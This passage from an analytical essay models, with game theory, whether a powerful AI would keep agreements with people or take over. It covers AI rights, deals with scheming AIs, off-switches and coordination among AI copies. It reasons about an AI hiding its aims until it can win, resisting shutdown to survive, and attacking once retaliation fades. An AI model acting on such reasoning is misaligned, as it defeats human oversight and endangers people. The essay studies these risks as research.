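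|---|---|---|---|
| Expected points if both split | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Expected points if either flips | 5 | 55 | 155 |
| Choices to flip | 27% | 63% | 66% |
| Pairs in which both split | 51% | 13% | 8% |

Students were more than twice as likely to choose conflict when there might be later rounds. Peace occurred less often than individual students chose it because one student could end it for both. Raising the continuation probability from 0.5 to 0.75 made no statistically significant difference overall, although it did in one of the three sessions. Of the 72 students, 39 chose conflict more often at both of these probabilities than when there was only one round, and another 8 came close to this pattern.

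The results show that many people will eliminate a rival when the payoffs favour it, and that a longer future leads them to do so. They are weaker evidence about norms, because the students had to choose between an expensive truce and a coin toss, had no option to disarm, and could lose only points. Still, 27% chose the coin toss when there was only one round, though it lowered their expected earnings. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some students may have liked risk or misunderstood the game.

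In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) found a similar effect in a different experiment, which had no arms costs and in which one side's bargaining strength was going to change. The more likely the players were to continue interacting, the more likely they were to end up in a wasteful conflict, because the side that expected to become weaker had more to lose by waiting.

Patience might also help prevent conflict. McBride and Skaperdas note that people who value the future highly have more reason to invest in courts and other institutions that could enforce a disarmament agreement. But these take time to build and would have to be strong enough to restrain both sides. An agent that expected to overpower the institutions would have less reason to help build them, or might support them only until it was ready to attack.

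### Is a takeover the last round?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligent AI to break any agreement it made while it was weak. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare a takeover to the final round of a prisoner's dilemma. The usual objection is that people in real life never know which round is the last, because they may always meet again and their reputations follow them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it is sometimes fairly obvious that the game is over, because one party has become so powerful that there is no realistic chance of later retaliation. They give the example of European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans.

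The argument requires only that the stronger party can tell when retaliation has stopped being a threat, whether or not the number of rounds is agreed. Random match lengths, like those in Axelrod's second tournament, would not help sustain cooperation with an agent that decides when the match ends.

The comparison with a last round understates the problem in one respect. A player who defects in the final round of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma gains 2 points, and then the game stops. An agent that takes over keeps receiving payoffs, and these may be its main reason for acting. Its future is as long as before but no longer depends on the others' goodwill.

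If people were sure that an agent would attack in round 100, they would have a strong reason to disarm it by round 99. The agent therefore gains by keeping them unsure of its aims and strength, much as the rational player does in Kreps and colleagues' model. The uncertainty that makes cooperation possible in that model could let the agent survive until it can win.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that people often cooperate even when they are unlikely to meet again. They attribute this partly to instincts that natural selection could shape only crudely, and partly to cultures that prize honour. The last-round argument is therefore about incentives. An agent that valued keeping agreements for its own sake would gain less from betrayal than the model's payoffs imply, and might not attack at all.

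### What if fighting does not pay?

The opposing case is that conflict uses up resources and nobody can be sure of winning. People fighting for survival can badly damage a stronger enemy, and they adapt as the fight goes on. A powerful agent might therefore do better to trade with them or avoid them. Greater capability could make attack easier, but it could also make it easier to find resources nobody else is using, so it doesn't settle whether the agent would attack.

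The prospects for cooperation depend heavily on how a model treats the destruction caused by conflict. McBride and Skaperdas assume that conflict destroys the same amount however heavily the two sides are armed. In an extension of their model where the sides choose how much to spend on arms, more patient sides spend more. If conflict destroys half the prize, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles this spending, which makes an armed peace harder to sustain. Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Costs of Conflict*, argue that it is more reasonable to let the destruction depend on how many arms there are. Cooperation is then more likely in their model because heavy spending on arms makes war more destructive, although it still makes peace expensive.

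The takeover model can show which losses would deter a patient agent. Each row below changes one number and keeps the others fixed.

| Change to the model | Chance of success needed at 0.9 | Chance of success needed at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| The attack costs 80 instead of 20 | above 1 | 0.38 |
| Keeping control costs 6 in every round, so W falls to 4 | above 1 | 0.8 |
| Failure is worth −10 per round instead of 0 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
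| Cooperation is worth 7 per round instead of 3 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

Quadrupling the points spent on the attack rules it out at a discount factor of 0.9 but hardly affects an agent with a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that expects to rule for a very long time might find one terrible war worth fighting. Having to spend points in every later round is a better deterrent. If putting down resistance took 6 points per round, the agent would need an 80% chance of success even at a discount factor of 0.99. If control were worth less than 3 points per round after subtracting this spending, the agent should never attack.

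Avoidance works in the model like a higher value of R. An agent that can get 7 points per round by leaving everyone alone has much less to gain by attacking. But an agent that doesn't attack people can still harm them. People with no wish to fight other species have destroyed many of their habitats because they wanted the land. The model counts only the agent's payoffs, so it cannot distinguish peaceful coexistence from this kind of neglect.

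The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the numbers. Those who expect conflict to be costly (a high C) also think p is uncertain, failure could be disastrous, and trade or avoidance would give the agent most of what it wants. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a superintelligence that has already gained control, so they take p to be close to 1 and see no threat of later retaliation. They also think W is far above R, since keeping a bargain with humanity would mean giving up a substantial share of the universe's resources.

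No experiment has measured these quantities for an advanced AI. Wars between states are an imperfect guide, because even the strongest states have had rivals and have depended on people who could refuse to obey. The costly-conflict argument is most convincing for an agent whose opponents can still hurt it. If an agent is certain to succeed and loses nothing in the attack, the condition for attacking becomes W > R, so it should cooperate only if other people, left free, are worth at least as much to it as everything it could take from them.

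## Could the weaker side secure cooperation beforehand?

While an agent can still lose, the weaker side has time to give it reasons not to attack. The weaker side could make peace more profitable through trade, or offer the agent something now in return for a promise of restraint later.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein, makes the most detailed case for trade. It proposes that advanced AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. These rights are meant to protect people, so the argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious or deserve rights for their own sake.

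### Why present law might lead to conflict

The argument applies to AIs that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically and are moderately powerful. Conflicting goals could arise by accident, because developers train AIs with rewards and cannot write goals into them directly. In one experiment, an AI learned to collect apples and protective shields in a world full of monsters. When researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields even though they were now useless. Conflict could also arise without such a failure, if rival groups each built an AI that served only their own side.

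Strategic reasoning means predicting what others will do and planning around it. An AI without this ability would not foresee that its owner might switch it off. Moderate power means the AI has some chance of escaping or defeating human control, but takes a real risk if it tries. Salib and Goldstein think a very wide range of systems has moderate power, and that law can make a difference only within that range. People can control weaker AIs without giving them rights, and much stronger ones could reliably overpower humanity.

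Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. Any time it spends on its own goals is a loss to the owner, who therefore has reason to retrain it or replace it with a system whose goals are closer to the owner's. The AI cannot achieve its goals once it is switched off, so it has reason to resist. Police and governments would side with the owner, so the AI also has reason to disable humanity as a whole.

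Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack is any attempt to disempower the other side permanently, so shutting down or retraining the AI counts as one. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

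This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with legal penalties would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down and so has nothing more to lose.

The payoffs are illustrative, and only their order matters here. They rest on the assumptions that attacking is profitable, that it favours whoever strikes first, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit the situation, including some in which peace is easier to reach. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

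### Why a right not to be harmed might not be enough

An obvious remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Owners could still make them work almost entirely for human goals, so humans would then be choosing between exploiting AIs and ignoring them.

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

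The only equilibrium is for people to exploit the AI and for the AI to obey. The AI gets 1,500 by obeying and would get 1,000 by rebelling. This outcome is peaceful, but if people stopped exploiting the AI, it would gain by attacking them, getting 5,000 instead of 3,000.

The peace is also fragile. Exploitation has to leave the AI with more than 1,000, or it will rebel, and people with more than 3,000, or they will prefer to ignore the AI. The two sides therefore need more than 4,000 to share. The total is large enough if a one-sided attack in the original game is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999, and nobody knows the true figure.

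Even with favourable payoffs, the AI might not believe the right would last. Everything the AI gains from the right comes at people's expense, so people would always be tempted to withdraw it, especially if they expected the AI to become stronger. A declining state may attack a rising one for the same reason.

### How small contracts could change the game

Salib and Goldstein argue that contracts are different because both sides gain from them. They model an ordinary sale as a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If a court can make a cheater pay damages, cheating yields 2 instead of 5, so honest dealing, which yields 3, becomes the better choice.

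A contract never to attack each other would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. The contracts that matter are small exchanges, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. The AI would need property rights so that nobody could confiscate its earnings, and a right to sue for damage so that nobody could threaten it into accepting bad terms.

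Each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and a successful attack is worth 5,000 but ends the game. If the two sides keep trading, each has gained 5,001 after 1,667 exchanges. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both would then do better by trading than by attacking.

This result leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would, in general, only increase the number of exchanges needed, but this holds only for very patient players. With a discount factor of δ, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.9995, about 3,600 exchanges are enough. At 0.999, an endless series of exchanges is worth only 3,000, so no number is enough. An AI that made thousands of contracts a day might well have a high enough discount factor from one to the next, but if each round took a year, it would have to be extraordinarily patient.

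A more serious problem is how the model treats an attack that follows a period of trade. It sets the attacker's total payoff at 5,000, however much the attacker has already earned. But an AI that had traded peacefully for years would presumably keep what it had gained, and would compare an attack only with future trade.

The three-round example in the article's appendix shows the difference. Each round of trade is worth 4, so trading throughout is worth 12, while a surprise attack gives the attacker a total of 10 regardless of earlier gains. If the attacker could keep those gains, attacking in the last round would give it 18. Both sides would then attack in that round, and backward induction would undo the earlier cooperation as well. Trade can therefore restrain an AI only if the trading has no foreseeable end, a condition that Salib and Goldstein accept. The 5,000 must also include everything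 a victorious AI could later produce alone. If that came to more than 3 points per round indefinitely, then the more patient the AI, the stronger its reason to attack, as in the takeover model.

Even if trade is worth more than an attack, peace is not the only equilibrium. A side that expects to be attacked should still attack first, since it would get 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. How confident a side needs to be that the other will stay peaceful depends on the value of trade.

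| Total value of trade to each side | Confidence needed that the other will not attack |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
| 30,000 | 4% |

The 1,667th exchange therefore makes peace possible but not likely, and making it safe would take much larger gains. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AIs rights early, while they are still too weak to be a threat. People would be giving up profits they could have taken by force, which might convince later AIs that people meant to keep the peace.

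Some evidence suggests that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Salib and Goldstein also describe a valuable trading class that was not safe. The Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism, and used the money to find more victims. This damaged trade throughout the country, but the king and nobility could do little to stop it. They use the case to show that traders need legal protection. It also shows that being useful does not always protect people from an institution that can take their wealth.

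### What comparative advantage leaves out

An AI has a reason to keep trading with people only while they have something to offer it. According to the standard economic principle of comparative advantage, they can still have something to offer when the AI is better at every task, because the gains from trade depend on how much of something else each side gives up to do a task.

In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but half an hour of her time is worth $500, so she should hire Betty.

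The same reasoning could apply to an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. Suppose that in an hour it can find 100 primes or make 10 repairs to its servers, while a person can find one prime or make one repair. For each repair it makes, the AI finds 10 fewer primes, while the person finds only one fewer. If the AI trades for each repair with goods it can produce in the time it takes to find 9 primes, it gains one prime per repair, and the person gets far more than an hour's work would otherwise bring. If the AI could find 1,000 primes an hour but still make only 10 repairs, it would find 100 fewer primes for each repair it made, so it would have even more reason to hire someone.

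This calculation compares trading with not trading and assumes that each side keeps what it already has in both cases. It leaves out what the stronger side could gain by taking the other's resources. Suppose the land, food and electricity that support the person for that hour could instead run machines that find 50 primes. By keeping the person alive, the AI gains one prime from trade but gives up those 50. It would be 49 primes better off if it took the resources and made the repair some other way, giving up 10 primes as before. Lower wages can't solve this, because even someone who worked for nothing would save the AI only 10 primes.

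Salib and Goldstein accept this objection and argue that its strength depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of energy, people are using up what it needs most, and it would have a strong incentive to let them "starve in the dark". If it is short of specialised computer chips, people hardly compete with it, because they don't need those chips to live. They add that a powerful AI might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. That would protect people only if the AI then had little use for more energy. An AI whose goal was to find as many primes as possible might build more chips and run short of energy again.

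Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar objection in his 2024 essay *The Sun Is Big, But Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight*. He pointed out that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people will keep their horses once they have cars. He also rejected the idea that an AI would leave Earth alone because the sunlight Earth receives is such a small part of the Sun's output. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, but a billionaire will not give a stranger $77 just because he would hardly miss it.

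The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that if sparing people takes so few resources, an AI that cared about them even very slightly might do it. This seems to be the best reply to the point about sunlight, but it relies on the AI's values rather than trade to protect people.

Another common argument is that a superintelligence would not trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace's *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023) disputes the comparison. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning places that people can't reach or driving off other insects. The main obstacle is that nobody can explain the job to them or agree on a price with them. People and AIs can already talk to each other, so this obstacle would not apply.

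Grace's argument shows that trade can be possible despite a large difference in intelligence, but not that the stronger side would choose it. If people could talk to ants, they could also threaten them, and no court would protect the ants. A builder who wanted the land under an anthill would probably still clear it, because the land would be worth more than anything the ants could do in return.

### What happens when the AI becomes stronger

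Salib and Goldstein agree that their proposal fails for a sufficiently powerful AI, but they think it would have to be very powerful. War between people and an AI, like war between states, would cause losses that leave room for a peaceful division both sides would prefer. For those losses to stop mattering, the AI would have to be almost certain of winning with little loss to itself. It would also have to win so quickly that people had no time to destroy what it wanted.

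Such an AI might also have nothing to gain from trade. Salib and Goldstein say this would happen if it faced no limits on its time, energy or computing power, or if people used up the resource it was short of. The second condition is much easier to meet. Their argument could fail to apply to an AI that was far from omnipotent, if it could win easily and had a use for the land people live on.

Rights might help an AI to reach that point. With money and property, it could buy weapons, political influence, or computing power to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack almost at once, so at worst rights delay the conflict. But a delay could leave people worse off, because they would have some chance of winning an early war and none of winning a later one against a much stronger AI. If they had a 50% chance of winning the early war, and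 rights led either to lasting peace or to certain defeat, then rights would improve their chances of survival only if lasting peace were more likely than defeat. Salib and Goldstein argue that the benefits are likely to outweigh the risks, but they don't estimate these probabilities.

Their main remedy is to attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs from investing in weapons and political influence or from improving themselves without human oversight, and could require them to record how they used computing power. An AI with property would have something to lose by disobeying. Because a breach might do no immediate harm, Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how far it helped the AI towards ungovernable power. But a fine deters only an agent that expects to pay it, so an AI that was about to escape the courts' reach could ignore it.

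They also recommend technologies that would leave an AI worse off if it attacked, such as an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced chips. An off switch could be useful even if it sometimes failed. In the takeover model, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 should attack only if it has at least a 50% chance of success. A switch that worked 60% of the time would reduce an otherwise certain victory to a 40% chance, which is enough to deter that agent. It would not deter an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, which needs only a 32% chance.

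### Why a promise might not help

People could also ask an AI to promise restraint while they can still shut it down. They might let it grow into a superintelligence if it agreed to devote part of the universe's resources to a future people would want. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this bargain in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. Their strongest reason, which is separate from the last-round argument, would hold even if some AIs were completely sincere.

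They imagine a laboratory whose AI is still weak. A reckless developer is two months away from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the laboratory's AI. A deal between the laboratory and its AI would benefit both, and the AI might be able to bind itself. But the laboratory could not tell it apart from an AI that was lying, or one that was mistaken about what it would do once it was far more intelligent. The AI could offer tools for checking its honesty, but people would then have to know whether the tools worked.

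Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to buying a used car. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart should buy only if the car has more than an 80% chance of working. Honest sellers lose business because of the dishonest ones. A clever seller might also deal honestly with mechanics and sell broken cars to everyone else. Similarly, an AI's record of keeping promises that people could check may be weak evidence that it will keep promises they can't check.

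An AI may also change a great deal between making a promise and being able to break it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. Both writers accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, particularly if developers have trained them to behave honourably, but expect this training to fail in a superintelligence. Nobody has been able to test that prediction. Even if it is wrong, the verification problem remains, because people would have to decide whether to trust the AI before finding out if the training had lasted.

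For the deal to work, people would have to be able to examine a young AI and predict whether the superintelligence it became would keep its word, and they would have to refuse to release any AI that failed this test. If they would release it anyway, it would gain nothing by being the kind of AI that keeps its word. Programs that can read each other's code can sometimes meet these conditions, but people can't yet read an AI's motives this way.

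A third party strong enough to enforce the deal could make verification less important. A court can enforce a sale but not a promise that takes effect after a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two superintelligences could supervise the building of a third and hand power to it in small steps, until it could carry out their agreement. People could not supervise the work closely enough to know whose interests the new system would serve. If an existing AI enforced the deal, they would need to verify its motives too.

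### Could people make deals with AIs that are still weak?

Some recent proposals avoid these problems by requiring less. In *Making Deals with Early Schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider AIs that secretly have goals of their own but are unlikely to succeed in a takeover. Developers could offer to pay such an AI for admitting its aims or for doing honest work on safety. The AI might accept because the developers may soon replace it with a system that has different goals.

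Suppose a takeover would be worth 100 to the AI and has a 2% chance of success, and the AI expects to get nothing if it fails or does not try. An attempt is worth 2, so the AI would do better to accept a guaranteed payment of 3. If the chance of success rises to 10%, the payment must be more than 10. The required payment is therefore smallest when the AI is weakest, although an attack would also be easiest to defeat then. People gain from the deal if the AI's help and the lower risk of an attack are together worth more to them than the payment.

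This kind of deal is easier to enforce because the AI does its part while people are still in control. They can check the work and pay only if it is satisfactory. But the AI has to trust people. It may suspect that the offer is only a test, or that the company will take the work and then delete the AI. Salib and Goldstein point out that an owner could do that without penalty under present law. Paying the AI immediately, perhaps in computing time, would reduce the problem but might make the AI more powerful. Paying later would be safer for people but would require the AI to trust them for longer.

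Lukas Finnveden addresses this lack of trust in *Being Honest with AIs* (2025). He argues that developers should be careful about deceiving AIs, because they may later need an AI to believe a genuine offer. He suggests that they could reserve a recognisable phrase and promise never to lie when using it. Developers routinely invent situations to test how AIs behave, so without such a signal, an AI might mistake a real offer for another test.

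Deals of this kind can secure work that people can inspect, but not restraint after a takeover. The most useful work may be help in detecting hidden motives. If an AI showed developers how to recognise a system that was waiting for a chance to act on such motives, and they could verify the method without trusting the AI, they would have better grounds for deciding which later promises to believe.

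## After taking control, would the agent still depend on anyone?

An agent that has taken control no longer fears punishment, but it may still need other people's work. A king whom nobody can overthrow still eats grain that farmers grow. If he takes the whole harvest, including the seed, the farmers will have nothing to plant and he will go hungry the next year. So a ruler who depends on other people's work has a reason for restraint even when nobody can retaliate.

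### Why a secure ruler might leave people something

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) contrasts roving bandits, who plunder a place and leave, with a stationary bandit, who settles, keeps other thieves out and takes a share each year as tax. Mancur Olson, an economist, got the idea while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily, but his army also suppressed bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits.

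Suppose a ruler's subjects produce 100 a year if he takes nothing, and 100(1 − t) if he taxes them at rate t. His revenue is then 100t(1 − t). A rate of 20% brings in 16, and so does a rate of 80%, because output falls to 20. His revenue peaks at a rate of 50%, which halves output and yields 25 a year.

He could instead seize everything they have, worth 100, after which they produce nothing. Taxing them forever is worth 25/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, so taxing is the better choice only if δ is above 0.75. Taxing is worth 250 if δ is 0.9 but only 50 if δ is 0.5, in which case he should take the 100.

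This resembles the condition for cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the subjects work less because work brings them less, not to punish anyone. The ruler is like the monopolist whose customers have no leverage but buy less when the price goes up.

Olson concludes that subjects had good reason to wish their king a long life. A ruler who expects to last only a year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it, and a ruler with no future at all behaves like a roving bandit. An AI that expected to run indefinitely might therefore seize less than most kings did. But no court can hold an autocrat to a promise, so the AI's subjects could not be sure of this and would invest less than if their property were safe.

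A stationary bandit also has a reason to provide public goods. If he collects half of any extra output, he gains by digging a canal that costs 10 a year and raises output by 30, because he gets 15 of it. If the canal raised output by only 15, he would get 7.5 and have no reason to dig it, even though he and his subjects together would gain.

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, call the ruler's interest in his subjects' output an "encompassing" stake. They prove that a majority that earns its living in the market takes less from society than an autocrat does, and that one with a large enough share of market income takes nothing for itself. In the example, if the rulers also receive a share w of what is left after tax, they maximise 100(1 − t)[t + w(1 − t)]. For w up to one half, the best rate is

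t = (1 − 2w)/(2 − 2w).

An autocrat with no share of after-tax income sets a tax rate of 50%, a ruling group with a third of it sets 25%, and one with half sets zero. The same formula describes a ruler who earns nothing in the market but cares about his subjects, if w is how much he values a unit of their income relative to a unit of his own. A ruler who valued their income half as much as his own would not tax them at all.

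The economics blog post *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) objects that much of Olson's argument treats the bandit as roughly a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. The assumption may fit a goal-maximising AI better than a dictator, since more resources would help with almost any goal. But if the AI's goal were about people themselves, such as getting everyone to hold a certain belief, it might ruin them to achieve it.

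A ruler might also let people govern themselves, but this could change little. Azfar and McGuire (2001) argue in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* that democratic local governments under an autocrat would stay inactive even if free to tax and spend, because shutting down would serve their voters best.

### What happens when machines earn more

Now suppose machines using the same land would bring the ruler 60 a year after upkeep. If they cost nothing to build, he can seize everything, collect 100 this year and get 60 in every later year. This is better than 25 a year at any discount factor, so he no longer has a reason for restraint.

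The subjects could lose out even if they were more productive than the machines. Untaxed, they would produce 100 a year, but the ruler cares about what he can collect, and a tax on output would raise at most 25. A fixed annual charge would raise more, because people who owe the same amount however much they produce keep anything extra they make. In principle, they could pay 61 and keep 39. But if they need 45 to live on, they can pay at most 55, and the ruler should still choose the machines.

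Olson uses similar reasoning to explain why hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves. Captives could not produce enough beyond their own subsistence to make guarding them worthwhile. A band with no use for its neighbours could leave them alone only if it also had no use for their land. Comparative advantage would not protect the subjects here either, since it leaves out what the ruler gains by taking their land.

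If the machines are expensive, the result depends on the ruler's patience. The table assumes they cost 300 at the start and begin earning in the second year.

| Discount factor | Tax the subjects forever | Seize everything and stop there | Seize everything and replace the subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 | −140 |
| 0.8 | 125 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 250 | 100 | 340 |
| 0.99 | 2,500 | 100 | 5,740 |

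The subjects are safe only if the ruler's discount factor is between 0.75 and about 0.87. A less patient ruler plunders them, and a more patient one invests in replacing them. The long horizon that would lead an AI to treat its subjects well in Olson's model could therefore also lead it to replace them.

Caring about the subjects' income helps less than it did before. A ruler with w at one half leaves them untaxed, but he values their income of 100 a year at only 50. Free machines that earn 60 a year would be worth more to him. Even if there were nothing to seize, w would have to be above 0.6 for him to keep his subjects. A ruler who minded killing or evicting people, apart from their lost income, might refuse to replace them however much the machines earned.

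### What armed groups in Congo did

Olson's theory is hard to test on the first states because they left few records. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) tested it in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the government had lost control of large areas and many armed groups ran their own territories. One group controlled 108 villages in 2017, taxed 38,480 adults, carried out censuses and punished theft and tax evasion.

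The study relies on two sudden changes in mineral prices. In 2000, Sony announced a new games console that used coltan, a mineral mined in the region, and the price of coltan rose from $90 to $590 per kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors looked for a safe investment. Coltan is bulky, and porters carry it out in bags of up to 75 kilograms, so an armed group can tax it on the road. Gold is easier to hide because on many days a miner produces a few grams at most.

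Ten surveyors reconstructed the history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites back to 1995. They spent a week in each village, interviewed households privately and compared the answers with those of locals they had trained to collect the village's history. Sánchez de la Sierra then compared places with and without each mineral as prices changed, controlling for lasting differences between places and for events that affected the whole region in a given year. He used American prices because armed groups could have influenced local ones.

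When the price of coltan rose, armed groups settled at the coltan mines, taxed the output and provided security. When the price of gold rose, they settled in the villages where miners' families spent their earnings, and taxed people and markets. Doubling the coltan price raised an index of these activities at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations, and doubling the gold price raised a similar index in the villages by 0.33.

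Settling down was violent. The share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 in gold areas. The groups' services also depended on their source of income. During the coltan boom, they dismantled tax offices and courts in villages near the coltan mines, presumably because taxing the mines paid better. This fits the machine example, in which a ruler loses interest in his subjects once his income comes from elsewhere.

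Sánchez de la Sierra estimated whether people were better off using an index that combined households' cattle purchases, the number of weddings and the number of people moving into each village. Control by a militia was associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in this index, and control by members of the Congolese army, who were running illegal protection rackets, with an increase of 0.32. Control by outside groups, many of them linked to foreign ethnic interests, brought no clear benefit.

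These groups may have chosen villages that were already doing well. To address this, he also used a 2003 peace agreement that made several groups withdraw, comparing the villages they left with villages that no group had held. The estimated benefit of militia control rose to 0.71 standard deviations, and there was still no reliable benefit from outside groups.

| | Village militias | Regional militias | Army members | Outside groups |
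|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of periods of armed control | 18% | 19% | 26% | 37% |
| Periods in which households saw the group as legitimate | 75% | 20% | 69% | 17% |
| Years in which the group provided security at mines | 67% | 62% | 69% | 62% |

All four types provided security about equally often, so security doesn't explain who benefited. Sánchez de la Sierra's explanation is that people gain when a group's aims include their welfare. The table only partly supports this, because regional militias account for most of the benefit from militias, yet households saw them as legitimate hardly more often than they did outside groups.

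The study supports Olson's claim that armed men will govern when governing is profitable, though it relies on people's memories of events up to two decades old. None of these groups was dominant. They had armed rivals, and villagers could hide gold or move away, so some of the groups' restraint may have come from competition.

This kind of restraint need not involve a norm. Olson compares a stationary bandit to a rancher who makes sure his cattle have water and protection. The rancher shares no rule with his cattle, so he could sell them without breaking one. A ruler who wanted people to invest might cultivate a reputation for moderate taxes, and his subjects might come to see those taxes as fair. That would be closer to a norm, but if he kept taxes moderate only for the revenue, he would stop once machines brought in more revenue than his subjects did.

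### Does a ruler need helpers?

A human ruler can't collect taxes from a whole country alone, and a few weaker people can overpower even the strongest person, so the ruler needs soldiers and officials who choose to obey. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), holds that how rulers treat people depends on how many backers they need. The selectorate is everyone with some say in who rules, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support keeps the ruler in office.

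Suppose a ruler has 1,000 to spend on staying in power. If he needs 10 backers, he can give each of them 100. If he needs 10,000, he can give each only 0.1, so he will probably do better to spend the money on roads or courts that benefit everyone. A small coalition is also very loyal when it is drawn from a large selectorate, the pool of people eligible to join, because anyone who helps a rival to power has little assurance of being one of the 10 backers he needs out of 1,000 eligible people.

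In this theory, needing many people's support leads a ruler to treat the population well. An AI whose machines did the work of soldiers and officials might not need anyone's support, and a human dictator with such machines would be in a similar position. If the machines always obeyed, neither would have to share anything with a coalition.

### Would copies of an AI need norms among themselves?

One argument against the idea of a lone dominant AI is that it would actually be many agents. A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, typically runs as a very large number of instances on different servers, each with its own inputs and instructions. These instances would have to work together to take over the world, so they might need something like a moral code before they gained control.

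Copies of the agent that want the same result still have to agree on who does what, which is a coordination problem. They have a cooperation problem only if they want different results. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defection is dominant if each copy counts only its own points. If both want the highest total, whoever gets the points, cooperation is dominant, because it raises the total from 5 to 6 when the other copy cooperates and from 2 to 5 when the other defects. This is true even in a one-shot game, so the copies need no norm to sustain cooperation.

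The copies can cooperate even if their goals only partly match. If each copy values the other's points at a fraction a of its own, it should cooperate with a cooperator if 3 + 3a is at least 5, and with a defector if 5a is at least 1 + a. Cooperation is therefore better in both cases when a is above two thirds, and defection is better in both when a is below one quarter. Between those values, each copy prefers to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects, so they may come into conflict over which one cooperates.

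An exact copy can also be a rival. If an AI's goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible, a copy of it has the same goal. But if its goal is to keep itself running, each copy will try to keep a different machine running, and they may compete for electricity. Such copies might well develop norms, because they would deal with each other constantly, could record who had cheated, and might punish cheating by withholding computing time. But if one copy could delete or rewrite the others, it would be a dominant agent among them.

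The same problem arises over time, between an AI and its successors. An AI that builds a more capable replacement cannot punish it later, much as a declining state cannot hold a rising one to its promises. If the AI's goal isn't about itself and the successor shares that goal, the AI loses nothing by being replaced. But if the AI wants to survive, or isn't sure what the successor will want, it has reason not to build one.

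Olson describes a related problem for human autocrats, who have reason to prevent any body from becoming independent and strong enough to choose the next ruler, because such a body could also remove the current one. That leaves the succession uncertain. An AI might avoid this problem if it could reliably check its successor's goals directly.

### Would a singleton fall apart?

An essay in the magazine Palladium argues that no singleton could last. Minds and governments, in this view, are united only while they act against outside resistance. A ruler of the whole world faces none, so its parts start competing for power. A large organisation needs specialised divisions, and each acquires practical interests that conflict with the others', even if all share the same ultimate values. The ruler's values are also unstable, because success changes the world in which they made sense. The essay's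 example is liberty, which it describes as a much less clear concept in America today than in the eighteenth century. The eventual result is internal war, which destroys any value that doesn't help to win it.

Human autocracies lend this some support. Olson observes that determined autocrats have survived while inflicting terrible suffering on their people. Those who fall usually do so for other reasons, such as a succession crisis, and another autocrat often takes over.

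But the comparison with governments assumes much of what it is meant to prove. Ministries and armies compete partly because the people in them want careers, budgets and safety. Two data centres that cared only about finding primes would have no such interests. They might disagree about the best method, but each would want to share any evidence that could resolve the disagreement.

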